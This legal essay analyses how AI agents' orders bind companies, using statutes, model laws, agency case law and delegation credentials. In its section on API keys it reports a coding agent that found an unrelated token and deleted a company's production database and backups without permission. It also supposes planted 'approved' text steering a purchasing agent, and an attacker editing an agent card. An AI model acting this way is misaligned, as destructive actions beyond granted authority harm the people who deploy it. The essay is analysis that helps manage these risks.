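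This is closer to what the commentators hoped to find in section 10(2). A business can ask for the relief, the wording seems to include a machine's own error, and the other side need not have known about the error. But a court may refuse, and the act gives little guidance on what relief to grant. A judge might cancel the extra year of forecasts, or shorten it to the months already delivered.

Maryland is the only other state with this act. Its attribution rule, set out in PocketLaw's *Determining attribution*, covers the acts of a person's electronic agent and anything else that binds the person "under agency or other law". The party relying on attribution must prove it. A Maryland seller of software could therefore argue that an order came from the buyer's electronic agent and, if that failed, that agency law made the buyer responsible for it.

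### Article 7: the person who uses the system

The most recent general text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide as UNCITRAL (2025). UNCITRAL drafts trade laws for countries to enact. Article 5 of the Model Law protects contracts that no person reviewed. Article 6(3) protects an offer or acceptance that relied on a changing source of information, such as a price feed, so the manufacturer couldn't challenge the valve order merely because its agent had acted on a live forecast from outside.

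Article 7 deals with attribution in four paragraphs. The first gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed on. A framework contract might provide that every order carrying the manufacturer's digital key counts as the manufacturer's order. The rules of an online marketplace can do the same if both parties have accepted them.

Without such a procedure, paragraph 2 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide looks for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists five factors that may be relevant:

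- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usages and the parties' established practices

The manufacturer is clearly the user, because it deployed the purchasing agent, set its limit and received the valves. The company that trained the underlying model had some control over how the agent behaved, but it received no valves and had no interest in buying any. The forecasting provider supplied the wrong quantity but didn't control the system that placed the order. The manufacturer doesn't have to know about each operation the system carries out.

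Paragraph 3 prevents a party from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. The order can therefore be attributed to the manufacturer even though nobody there expected it, and the manufacturer can still ask a court to set the contract aside for mistake.

According to the guide, article 7 is not intended to displace agency law, since the person using the system may be acting for somebody else. Suppose the manufacturer had hired a purchasing company that ran the AI agent. Article 7 would probably attribute the order to the purchasing company, and agency law would then decide whether that company had actual or apparent authority to bind the manufacturer.

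The Model Law also has no rules on the conduct of third-party service providers. UNCITRAL explains that in its earlier texts it assumed each party ran its own system or had someone run it on its behalf, but it now expects parties to use systems they can't fully control. The Model Law doesn't affect any claim a user may have against a provider over the design or operation of a system, nor does it create one or set a standard of care.

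### Article 8: actions nobody expected

Article 8 of the Model Law addresses how a party can escape a contract. UNCITRAL prints the article in square brackets because countries can enact the rest of the law without it. The delegates disagreed about whether it was needed, since existing contract law already deals with mistakes.

Under paragraph 1, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions are met. The first is that the party to which the action is attributed "could not reasonably have expected" it. The second is that the other side realized, or should have realized, that its counterpart had not expected the action.

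If the seller had supplied the manufacturer with about 500 valves a month for years, an order for 5,000 might satisfy the second condition. A new seller would have much less reason to be suspicious. The manufacturer could find the first condition harder to meet. It had connected its purchasing agent to an outside service and had put no cap in the ordering software, so a court might find an oversized order foreseeable. As errors by AI agents become better known, deployers will find it harder to claim that they couldn't have expected one. But sellers will also have more reason to question strange orders, which could help deployers on the second condition.

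The article covers unexpected results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties. It could therefore apply when a stranger plants the word "approved" in a file. But its protection is crude in a case like the valve order. If the seller can't rely on the order, there was no offer for it to accept, so the manufacturer has no contract even for the 500 valves it needed. The article sets no burden of proof, and paragraph 2 preserves other rules and agreements, including the law of mistake and trading-platform rules that reverse erroneous trades.

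The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it, which may take some time. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted its own model law on digital trade to help member states bring in UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law, as Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports. Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996. An older treaty, the Electronic Communications Convention of 2005, already recognizes contracts between automated systems. As of September 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) lists Singapore as a party and China as only a signatory.

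### Terms that companies can adopt themselves

The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts proposals for European law, has worked on both consumer and business contracts. In 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts as a proposed basis for legislation. These rules are broader than the UNCITRAL text because they cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant and the effects of using the assistant to make other contracts. They wouldn't apply to the manufacturer, because it isn't a consumer.

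*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that companies can put into their contracts without waiting for a new statute. The project is a collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 28, 2026 version is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved.

Its basic clause makes each party bear the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose one of four options for unexpected outcomes:

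| Option | How the user of the system can escape | The valve order, if it counts as unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| A | The outcome meets the contract's definition of "unexpected" | The manufacturer escapes |
| B | The user objects promptly, and the other party agrees to release it | The seller can refuse |
| C | The outcome meets the definition, and the user gives prompt notice; the user may choose to accept the outcome instead | The manufacturer can keep or reject the order, but must give notice promptly |
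| D | The outcome meets the definition, and the user gives prompt notice; without it, the user stays bound | The manufacturer is bound if it resells the valves before giving notice |

Option C has the weakness that Kerr saw in Roman slavery. The manufacturer could accept the order if the price of valves later rose and reject it if the price fell. Requiring prompt notice limits this weakness but doesn't remove it. Option D is tougher on a silent user, and in this respect resembles ratification, a principal's later acceptance of an unauthorized act.

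The definition of "unexpected" may matter more than the choice of option. Under one version, the test is whether the action falls outside limits in the contract itself, which the seller can read in advance. Under a second, the test is what the parties could reasonably expect. Under a third, it is whether the system departed from parameters that its user set "in accordance with this contract". The third version could perhaps let the manufacturer rely on its private $50,000 limit even though the seller had never heard of it, so a seller would be unwise to accept that version without asking what the limits are.

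The draft also covers companies that use a system the contract doesn't allow. In the strictest version, the company bears the effects of everything that system does, compensates the other party for its losses and, if the parties add an optional clause, can't argue in its defense that the outcome was unexpected. All of these terms bind only the parties who agree to them, so a contract between the manufacturer and the seller couldn't settle what the forecasting provider owes.

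### Attribution for the upstream message

The valve order involved two messages, which have to be attributed separately. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* would probably treat "approved: order 5,000 valves" as the provider's act, because the provider's tool sent it in the course of a subscription. It would treat the order to the seller as the manufacturer's act. The provider doesn't become the buyer of the valves merely because its message caused the order.

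Attribution does stop the provider from blaming its model for the message, so the manufacturer could argue that the provider breached the subscription contract by sending it a false statement. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the contract and on what "approved" meant in context, which section 9(b) leaves open.

In a country that had enacted article 8, the provider might have a defense against its customer, the manufacturer. It could argue that it had no reason to expect its forecasting agent to announce an approval, and that the manufacturer should have known this, since a forecasting company doesn't approve its customers' purchases. If a court agreed, the manufacturer could not rely on the word "approved" against the provider. The seller might still be able to enforce the order against the manufacturer, because a seller receiving an order for valves may have had no reason to suspect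 that the manufacturer's software had misunderstood a forecast.

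## When does an AI agent's output count as its deployer's word?

The statutes on automated contracts attribute a message to the company whose system sent it. They do not settle whether one company's message can commit another company, or how much a seller may infer from a message once the seller knows whose it is. Under agency law, both questions depend on a manifestation by the person to be bound.

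A manifestation can be a plain statement, such as the restaurant owner telling her merchant that Tom does the buying. It can also be giving someone a job that usually carries certain powers, or regularly paying for whatever they order. *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (Kimbell, 2019) repeats the four conditions that Lord Justice Diplock, an English appeal judge, set out in 1964. Someone must have represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract for the company. Whoever made that representation must have had actual authority to manage the company's business, or at least the part the contract relates to. The outsider must have relied on the representation, and the company must have had the legal capacity to make the contract.

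The condition about management could be hard to meet when the agent is an AI. An engineer who connects a purchasing agent to the suppliers' systems probably has no authority over purchasing, so the manufacturer might argue that nobody with the required authority presented the program to the seller. That argument is weak if the managers knew the program was placing orders and paid the invoices, because they then made the representation themselves.

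### Agents that vouch for themselves

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986). Two Danish shipowners agreed to buy a gas carrier from the trading company Mundogas for $5.75 million, provided that Mundogas hired the ship back for three years. Mundogas had authorized its chartering manager, Magelssen, to sell the ship. It had not authorized the three-year hire, and he knew it never would. The broker, Johannesen, gave Magelssen a share in the venture and told the buyers that Magelssen had sought and received specific approval. Magelssen then signed. A year into the hire, when shipping rates had fallen, Mundogas tried to return the ship, and the buyers' company, Armagas, sued.

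Armagas lost. The buyers knew that a chartering manager could not normally agree to such a long hire, so they could not rely on Magelssen's position. They had only Johannesen's story and Magelssen's own signature, and neither came from what Lord Keith called "the responsible management of Mundogas".

The trial judge had decided for Armagas on the theory that Magelssen's position allowed him to report an approval, even if he couldn't grant one. Lord Keith rejected this and quoted Lord Justice Goff, who had thought it odd that, under that theory, an agent who falsely claimed to have authority would not bind the company, but one who falsely claimed to have gone back and obtained it would.

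Lord Keith left room for a rare exception. If a company tells an outsider that its agent will go ahead only after getting approval, and the agent then goes ahead without it, the company might be unable to deny that approval was given. Such cases may be more common with software, because a company that automates its approvals has to tell its suppliers which messages to treat as final.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent had written to the seller, "I am authorized to spend $200,000." Under the agency view, that sentence counts for no more than Magelssen's signature. Under the tool view, it is the manufacturer's own statement because the manufacturer's system sent it, so the rule against self-made authority doesn't apply. The two views agree when the program belongs to another company. The provider's forecasting agent can't gain authority to spend the manufacturer's money by claiming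 it, and neither can the provider.

### Reporting somebody else's approval

In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*, decided seven years after *Armagas*, the English Court of Appeal held a bank to a letter from a manager who had no power to approve the loan. The manager ran the bank's Manchester office and had told the customer, First Energy, that only head office could approve the deal. He later sent a letter that amounted to an offer, without head office's approval, and First Energy accepted. Borrowers don't usually check with head office that a branch manager is telling the truth. According to Magrath (1993), in *An agent's apparent authority*, a newspaper law report of the case, Lord Justice Steyn thought that a ruling for the bank would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their customers negotiate.

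This looks much like the theory Lord Keith had rejected, and some lawyers doubted that *First Energy* was right. Lord Sumption (2012) reconciled the two cases in *Kelly v Fraser* for the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Jamaica and some other countries. Michael Fraser had moved J$14.7 million from an old pension plan into his new employer's plan. Only the plan's trustees could accept the transfer, and nobody told them about it. But Masters, who ran the employer's benefits department, wrote to Fraser that the plan had received and invested the money. When the plan closed, the trustees tried to leave the transfer out of Fraser's share of the surplus, which would have cut that share from about J$6.8 million to J$870,000.

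Sumption accepted that Masters could not approve the transfer. But the trustees had left it to his department to write to members, and pension trustees rarely write to members themselves. They had therefore held him out as the person who reports their decisions. In *Armagas*, by contrast, Mundogas had done nothing to present Magelssen as the person who reported his superiors' decisions. Sumption gives the example of a company secretary, who can't make the board's decisions but can tell outsiders what the board decided. *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel* (Naniwadekar, 2012) notes that Singapore's highest court had already reconciled the English cases in the same way.

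So a false "approved" can bind a company if the company set up the channel that carried it. Suppose the manufacturer has told the seller that orders above $50,000 need the purchasing director's approval. If the purchasing agent adds "the director has approved this" to its own $200,000 order, then under the agency view the order is like Magelssen's charter. If the manufacturer has also told its suppliers that approvals arrive from a separate approvals system, and that system sends "approved" by mistake, the seller is in First Energy's position. The tool view is harder to apply to the purchasing agent's added line, because the manufacturer's system sent it but the manufacturer had also warned the seller that an ordinary order would not be enough.

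The message in the valve order came from an outsider. The manufacturer had never made the provider its channel for approvals, so the message is closer to Johannesen's assurance to the buyers that somebody else had given permission than to Masters's letter. The answer could change if the manufacturer had bought a product that handled both forecasts and approvals, and had routed its director's decisions through it. The provider's "approved" would then be the expected way for the manufacturer's decision to arrive.

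The difference also affects how much the outsider can recover. Kimbell separates authority to make a deal from "conduit authority", which is authority only to pass on a decision. Someone who relied on the first can enforce the contract or claim the lost profit, but someone who relied on the second can generally claim only the losses that the reliance caused. A seller that makes $10 on each valve would claim $50,000 in the first case and perhaps $6,000 for packing and freight in the second. The distinction is not always clear. First Energy could enforce its contract because the manager's letter was itself an offer and not just news of a decision.

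### Domains, descriptions and job labels

Young (2006) held in *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* that Albert Arillotta's email address at Recovery Express's domain was not enough to bind the company to his railcar purchase. He compared the address with business cards, company cars and letterhead, and found no case in which one of these had been enough by itself. He called the shared office, telephone and fax numbers "red herrings" because CSX had learned of them from Arillotta. He also noted that CSX could have asked for a purchase order form before letting a stranger take the railcars.

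A web domain is similarly limited evidence of an AI agent's authority. If an order arrives from an address that the manufacturer controls, the seller knows that the manufacturer gave the program a place on its network, but not what the program may buy. However, companies don't normally set up an address such as "purchasing.manufacturer.com" for a program with no purchasing job, so a seller may learn more from the name in front of the domain than from the domain itself.

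*CSX* also limits the value of an agent's published self-description, such as the public card in the A2A standard. If the manufacturer's staff wrote a card that lists "places purchase orders" and posted it on the company's site, the card is the manufacturer's statement to anyone who reads it. If the program wrote the description itself in the middle of a negotiation, then under the agency view it is like the contact details in Arillotta's email. The seller must also have seen the card. Young observed that Arillotta's title couldn't help CSX because nothing showed that CSX knew his title. Likewise, a card can't help a seller whose software never downloaded it.

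A job label can be much stronger evidence, as a dispute over phonograph concerts shows. Thomas Edison's company hired singers for "tone tests", in which a singer performed a song and a phonograph then played it, so that the audience could compare the two. The company privately told its agent, Fuller, to promise singers payment only for the weeks in which local dealers booked them. Fuller hired a singer named Kidd without mentioning this condition. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc*, Hand (1917) held the company to Fuller's promise, because such a condition was "unheard of" when managers hired singers for recitals and the novelty of the tone test gave Kidd no reason to suspect one. On appeal, in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd*, Coxe (1917) noted that people knew Fuller as general supervisor of the musical division, and the Second Circuit upheld the jury's award of $6,885.45.

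Hand's reason for the rule was that companies appoint agents so that outsiders don't have to keep checking with the company, and they would lose that benefit if every secret instruction counted against the outsider. He would hold the company to deviations in how the agent carried out the job, but not to "a total departure" from it.

If the manufacturer introduces its program to suppliers as its "procurement agent", *Kidd* suggests that suppliers may expect it to have the powers of a person who buys parts. People have little experience of what AI procurement agents are usually allowed to do, but buying valves is as familiar as hiring singers was in 1917. The valve order exceeded the private limit by a significant amount, $150,000, but it was still for parts the factory used, whereas an order for a sports car would be a total departure from buying parts.

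An AI agent's title counts only if it comes from the company. Many agent frameworks let a developer type any role name into a settings file, and a program may call itself a procurement agent just because its instructions used that phrase. Courts tend to consider the title along with the company's other conduct. In the English case discussed in Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent*, a man sent emails from the company's address and signed them "Head of Global Markets". The directors received copies and didn't object. Managers who automatically receive copies of their AI agent's messages but never read them may be taking a similar risk.

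*Stavrinides* shows how past dealings can work against the outsider. A property developer produced a letter, signed by one relationship manager at his bank, that wrote off about £3 million of secured debt. The bank's earlier offers on his loans had been signed by both that manager and his boss. Kimbell treated the single signature as a sign that the manager lacked authority to do this alone. A seller that has always received large orders with two digital signatures would have the same problem if a large order arrived with only one.

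### A working key

An API key, or token, is a secret string that a program presents when it calls another company's system, which runs the call if the string is valid. In April 2026, a coding agent used one to delete a company's main database. First-hand accounts from both sides let us distinguish what the key could be used to do from what its owner had allowed.

The company was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a problem with a credential and searched for a token.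 The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the token was in an unrelated file and that PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. The token also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, including deletion, and Crane wrote that Railway had given no warning of this. The agent deleted the database and its backups with one call, in nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, doesn't dispute how the deletion happened. When a customer's program authenticates and requests an operation, the operation runs, so the agent "got the same answer" that an ordinary deployment script would have got. Railway later recovered the data and made every deletion through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were.

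Nothing PocketOS conveyed to the agent amounted to permission to delete its live data, so the agent had no actual authority to do so. (Crane reports that the agent later listed the safety rules it had broken, but the list is poor evidence of what the agent "believed", because a model can produce such a list whatever happened inside it at the time.) Apparent authority would require PocketOS to have indicated to Railway that whoever held this token could delete databases. PocketOS created the token, but Railway had decided what it could do. If a bank issued a card for checking balances, and the card could also close the account, the bank could hardly argue that its customer had told it that whoever held the card could close the account.

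Railway would have a better argument under the tool view. PocketOS chose to run the coding agent and left the token where the agent could read it, so the call would count as PocketOS's own act, as if an employee had typed a mistaken command. The contract between the two companies might lead to the same result. As far as the public accounts show, no court has decided the question, and Railway's recovery of the data removed most of the reason to sue.

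A signing key carries more weight when the company that owns it has told outsiders what its signature means. Suppose the manufacturer tells its suppliers that any order signed with the purchasing director's key has her approval. The purchasing agent then finds that key on a shared drive and signs the valve order with it. The agent has no more permission than Cursor did, but the seller is relying on the manufacturer's own statement about what the signature means.

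### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a digitally signed record of who authorized an AI agent, for what and within which limits. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building such records on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons. If the manufacturer adopted their design, it would work like this:

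1. The purchasing director logs in with an OpenID provider, a service that confirms people's identities. The provider issues an ID token for her.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the same provider. An agent-ID token identifies the program and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
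4. The agent presents the tokens to the seller. The seller's system checks the signatures and the limits before it accepts an order.

One agent can also pass the credential to another. In an example from South and colleagues, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and passes along the limits its user set. Bob replies with its reading of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice approves this reading, and Bob keeps to it. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, and will often pass on less. For example, a purchasing agent allowed to spend $50,000 might let a freight-booking agent spend $2,000.

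The director will probably write her limits in English, and software then has to turn them into fields that a computer can enforce. "Valves for the March run, no more than 50,000" could become a limit of $50,000 or of 50,000 valves. South and colleagues would have a person check the translation, but they acknowledge that people miss errors and that users who get too many approval requests start approving them without checking.

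Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to do something similar for purchases. It uses signed records called mandates. In the first version, if the buyer is present, the merchant signs a list of the goods and prices, and the buyer approves it by signing a cart mandate. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a product, a price ceiling and a deadline. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

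An intent mandate for "valves, up to $50,000, by Friday" would have shown the seller the buyer's limit. The seller would then have had great difficulty claiming that the mandate led it to believe the buyer had authorized a $200,000 order. In the restaurant story and in *Kidd*, the principal lost because the limit was secret. Deployers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to publish their limits, though a buyer may not want a seller to know how much it is willing to spend.

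South and colleagues expect verifiable credentials to reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority, since a seller could confirm actual authority instead of relying on appearances. That is probably right for routine orders. But a credential is also a very clear manifestation, so it will be central to any dispute about an order that went wrong. If the translation software had written "50,000 valves" and the director had signed without noticing, the seller could hold the manufacturer to the signed version.

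A valid signature shows that someone with the director's key signed these terms, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the director used the key herself, or that the company had given her the power to delegate purchasing, which Diplock's conditions require. It also doesn't show that the order makes sense. The purchasing agent could have ordered 1,250 valves for exactly $50,000 and passed every check, although the factory needed only 500.

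### A chain with three links

Suppose a sourcing firm buys parts from the seller on the manufacturer's behalf. The provider's forecasting agent sends "approved: order 5,000 valves" to the purchasing agent, which asks the sourcing firm to get 5,000 valves at up to $40 each. The firm's own AI agent then orders from the seller in the manufacturer's name.

At the first link, the manufacturer wants to hold the provider to the provider's message. The message counts as the provider's word, but the provider never suggested that its program could speak for the manufacturer's purchasing director. The manufacturer can therefore complain that the report was false, but it can't claim that the provider approved anything on the director's behalf.

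At the second link, the sourcing firm wants to hold the manufacturer to the request. Under the tool view, the request is the manufacturer's own statement. The sourcing firm is a company and can legally be an agent, so if it reasonably understood that the manufacturer wanted 5,000 valves, it had actual authority to buy them. The $50,000 limit doesn't matter because the manufacturer never told the firm about it. Under the agency view, the firm would first have to show that the manufacturer had presented the purchasing agent as able to give such instructions. Their contract might do that if it named the system that would send requests.

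At the third link, the seller wants to hold the manufacturer to the order. For 5,000 valves, it can rely on the sourcing firm's actual authority, even if it has never heard from the manufacturer. But if the sourcing firm's agent ordered 8,000 to get a bulk discount, the seller must rely on apparent authority. For that, it needs something from the manufacturer that it has seen itself, such as a published list of approved buyers or a history of paying for the firm's earlier orders. The firm's claim that it buys for the manufacturer is not enough, and neither is the manufacturer's request to the firm, which the seller never saw.

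The seller can rely on some evidence that comes through an intermediary. Sumption quotes an earlier English judge, Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson, who asked why a company should not be bound if it lets X speak for it and X wrongly tells an outsider that Y has authority. So if the manufacturer's purchasing agent had told the seller that the sourcing firm could order in the manufacturer's name, the seller could use that statement against the manufacturer. Under the agency view, the seller would also have to show that the manufacturer had put the purchasing agent in a position to vouch for others' authority. Even a complete record of the messages in the chain would not be enough if none of them could be traced back to the manufacturer.

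The sourcing firm might hand the job to a second buying firm, which would then be a subagent. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, the sourcing firm needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, and it is responsible to the manufacturer for the subagent's mistakes. If the manufacturer had forbidden the sourcing firm to delegate the work, the seller could show apparent authority only by pointing to something the manufacturer said or did that suggested delegation was allowed.

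The "subagents" that a root agent creates inside one company's system are not subagents in this sense, because they are programs, not persons. The purchasing agent is also a program, so it did not appoint the sourcing firm as a subagent. On the tool view, the manufacturer itself appointed the firm through its own software.

Some AI agents will trade without naming anyone behind them. A seller that doesn't know there is a principal can't believe the principal authorized the agent, so it can't claim apparent authority. Section 2.06 of the Restatement fills much of this gap. A hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected had it known about the principal. The principal may also be liable if it knew what the agent was doing, knew that others might act on it, and took no reasonable steps to tell them the facts.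 So leaving its name off an order probably won't protect a deployer when its agent exceeds a spending limit. These rules are written for legal agents, so a court would have to apply them to the deployer's own software by analogy or treat the order as the deployer's own act.

### After permission ends

Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can withdraw an agent's actual authority at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, as when nobody tells a merchant that the employee he deals with was fired. Under section 3.11, apparent authority ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

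Withdrawing a credential can leave the same gap, though usually a shorter one. Suppose the director revokes the purchasing agent's delegation token at 9:00, and the seller's system updates its list of revoked tokens at half past every hour. An order that arrives at 9:20 looks valid to the seller. The manufacturer would probably have to honor it if hourly checks were normal in the trade, or if the manufacturer had agreed to them. South and colleagues point out that agents could save time by presenting tokens without the full login procedure, but services would then have less assurance that the tokens are still current.

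An expiry time gives better protection because the seller can read it in the token. If the token expired at 8:00, the seller has no basis for relying on it at 9:20, even if the director forgot to revoke it. However, if the manufacturer has already paid for six orders placed with expired tokens, it has given the seller reason to disregard the expiry time.

The manufacturer may also have made manifestations of the purchasing agent's authority outside the credential. If it once emailed its suppliers that the agent handles all valve orders, revoking a token doesn't withdraw that email. The manufacturer should write to the same suppliers to say the agent no longer has that authority, and disconnect the agent.

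### Forged and planted messages

If a stranger sends an order in the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer has made no manifestation, and the seller has to rely on estoppel under section 2.05 of the Restatement. That claim would depend on whether the manufacturer was careless or knew about a mistake and did not correct it.

A manufacturer might be careless in this sense if it left its ordering key in a public code repository and a stranger copied the key and used it to order valves. The case for liability would be stronger if the seller emailed to confirm a strange order and the manufacturer ignored the message for a week. By contrast, an officer of Recovery Express called CSX several times after CSX's invoices arrived. CSX's employee didn't call back, apparently because Arillotta had told him not to. Those calls came after CSX had handed over the railcars, but they are the kind of step that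 section 2.05 requires.

The seller must also have changed its position. Shipping the valves would count, and turning away another buyer might. In *Kelly v Fraser*, Sumption explained that under English law the harm doesn't have to be measurable in money, and losing a real chance to do something else can be enough. An automated seller may accept an order in a second but not act on it until the next morning. If the manufacturer reports the forgery that evening, the seller has probably lost nothing that estoppel would protect.

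A document can be a forgery and still bind the company if the forger is an insider whom the company presented as able to issue it. Kimbell found that the letter in *Stavrinides* was a forgery, although an employee had signed it on the bank's real letterhead. He still considered apparent authority, because an agent's fraud is not in itself a defense. The developer lost because the bank had never presented the employee as someone who could write off loans or announce that others had done so. Kimbell also found that the developer knew this.

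If a stranger instead plants the word "approved" in a file that the purchasing agent reads, the order that follows is genuine. Under the tool view, the order is the manufacturer's act. Under the agency view, the seller can still rely on whatever the manufacturer had told it about the purchasing agent, despite the hidden text. The seller doesn't need estoppel under either view.

The seller would need estoppel to bind the manufacturer if a stranger had changed something the seller relied on. Suppose an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's website and edits the purchasing agent's public card, raising the stated limit from $50,000 to $1 million. The new figure appears on the manufacturer's site but is not the manufacturer's statement. A seller who accepted a $200,000 order because of it would have to show that the manufacturer had been careless, perhaps by leaving the page open to anyone with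 an old password, or had noticed the change and left it up. The seller would also have to show that its reliance was justified, which is harder to judge when only another program read the card.

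## Can one AI agent reasonably rely on another?

When the purchasing agent ordered 5,000 valves, the seller's software accepted within a second, and nobody at the seller saw the order until the next morning. Under the agency view, the seller can enforce the order only if it reasonably believed that the purchasing agent had authority, but nobody there had any belief about this order when the software accepted it. A similar difficulty arises under the tool view, because the manufacturer can still plead mistake if the seller had reason to know of the error. A court would then have to decide what the seller had reason to know when only its software had handled the order.

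### Whose belief counts?

One candidate is the seller's programmer, who may have believed, when writing the order-taking software, that registered customers authorize the orders they send. But that belief would have been about customers in general, and the programmer may work for a software company that has never heard of the manufacturer.

A better candidate is the seller itself, on the day it switched the system on. Its sales director probably assumed that customers stand behind their systems' orders. That should be enough for a routine order, just as the wine merchant doesn't reconsider Tom's authority each time Tom orders a case. The assumption helps less with an order nobody foresaw, because a director who expected orders of about 500 valves had no opinion about an order for 5,000.

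Any opinion the employee forms on finding the order the next morning comes too late to explain why the seller accepted it, but it still matters for what happens next. If the employee thinks the quantity looks like a typing error and ships the valves anyway, the seller will struggle to argue that it shipped them in reasonable reliance on the order.

A court could also ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from the same data, rather than look for a real belief. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for such objective standards in general. Contract law already takes a party's intention to be whatever a reasonable person would understand it to be. They argue that where the law does consider someone's actual state of mind, the best reason is usually to protect human liberty. For example, people might say less about politicians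 if they could be sued for an innocent error. Programs have no such liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would either ascribe intentions to a program or hold the people who use it to an objective standard of conduct.

Their main examples are defamation and copyright, so applying the idea to reliance is an extension. But they argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce the care anyone owes, and this principle fits the seller well. The seller should be treated as if a competent sales clerk had read the order. That means attributing to it both the belief the clerk would have formed and any doubts the clerk would have had.

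*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making the system a legal person. A court could perhaps attribute a belief to the seller's software in the same way. It would still need an objective standard to decide whether the belief was reasonable, so this approach seems to add a step without changing the result.

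### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on what a company knows when its software makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where customers could swap bitcoin (BTC) for ether (ETH). It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly posts offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. Quoine's Quoter Program used prices from other exchanges to post these offers.

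The trouble passed through several automated systems:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost its outside prices and stopped posting new offers. Nobody got a warning, because the alert was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, other traders used up the old offers, until very few were left.
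3. The exchange's software used those offers to calculate whether customers could repay their loans. It wrongly concluded that two of them, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were in trouble. It automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available, so that they could repay the ETH they had borrowed.
4. B2C2, another trader, ran software that set its prices by looking at the 20 best offers on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had put in this "deep price" so that the program would always have a number to work with.
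5. The exchange matched the forced purchases with B2C2's offers in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate of 0.04 BTC.

B2C2 received about 3,092 BTC for 309 ETH, which had been worth about 12 BTC. The exchange's software had not checked whether its customers could pay, and it sold 3,000 BTC on behalf of Pulsar, a customer that owned about 13.5 BTC.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its two customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The trial judge ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim, and four of the five appeal judges agreed.

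### The programmer or the reasonable trader?

The majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. It gave an example in which B tells A something false, which leads A to accept an offer from C at a price A would otherwise have refused. A is still bound if C knew nothing about the falsehood and had no part in it. The valve order is very similar, with the provider's forecasting agent as B, the manufacturer as A and the seller as C.

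The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Since no person had taken part in the trades, it looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the deep price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he wasn't. Boonen wanted to keep his program running and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions, and he had lowered the deep price from 50 BTC to 10. His email didn't help Quoine because it showed only what he thought after the trades.

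Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he found the answer in the email. He thought the majority's approach left out the state of the market at the time of the trade, which is usually the best evidence that a price is an error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should be decisive, since a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades.

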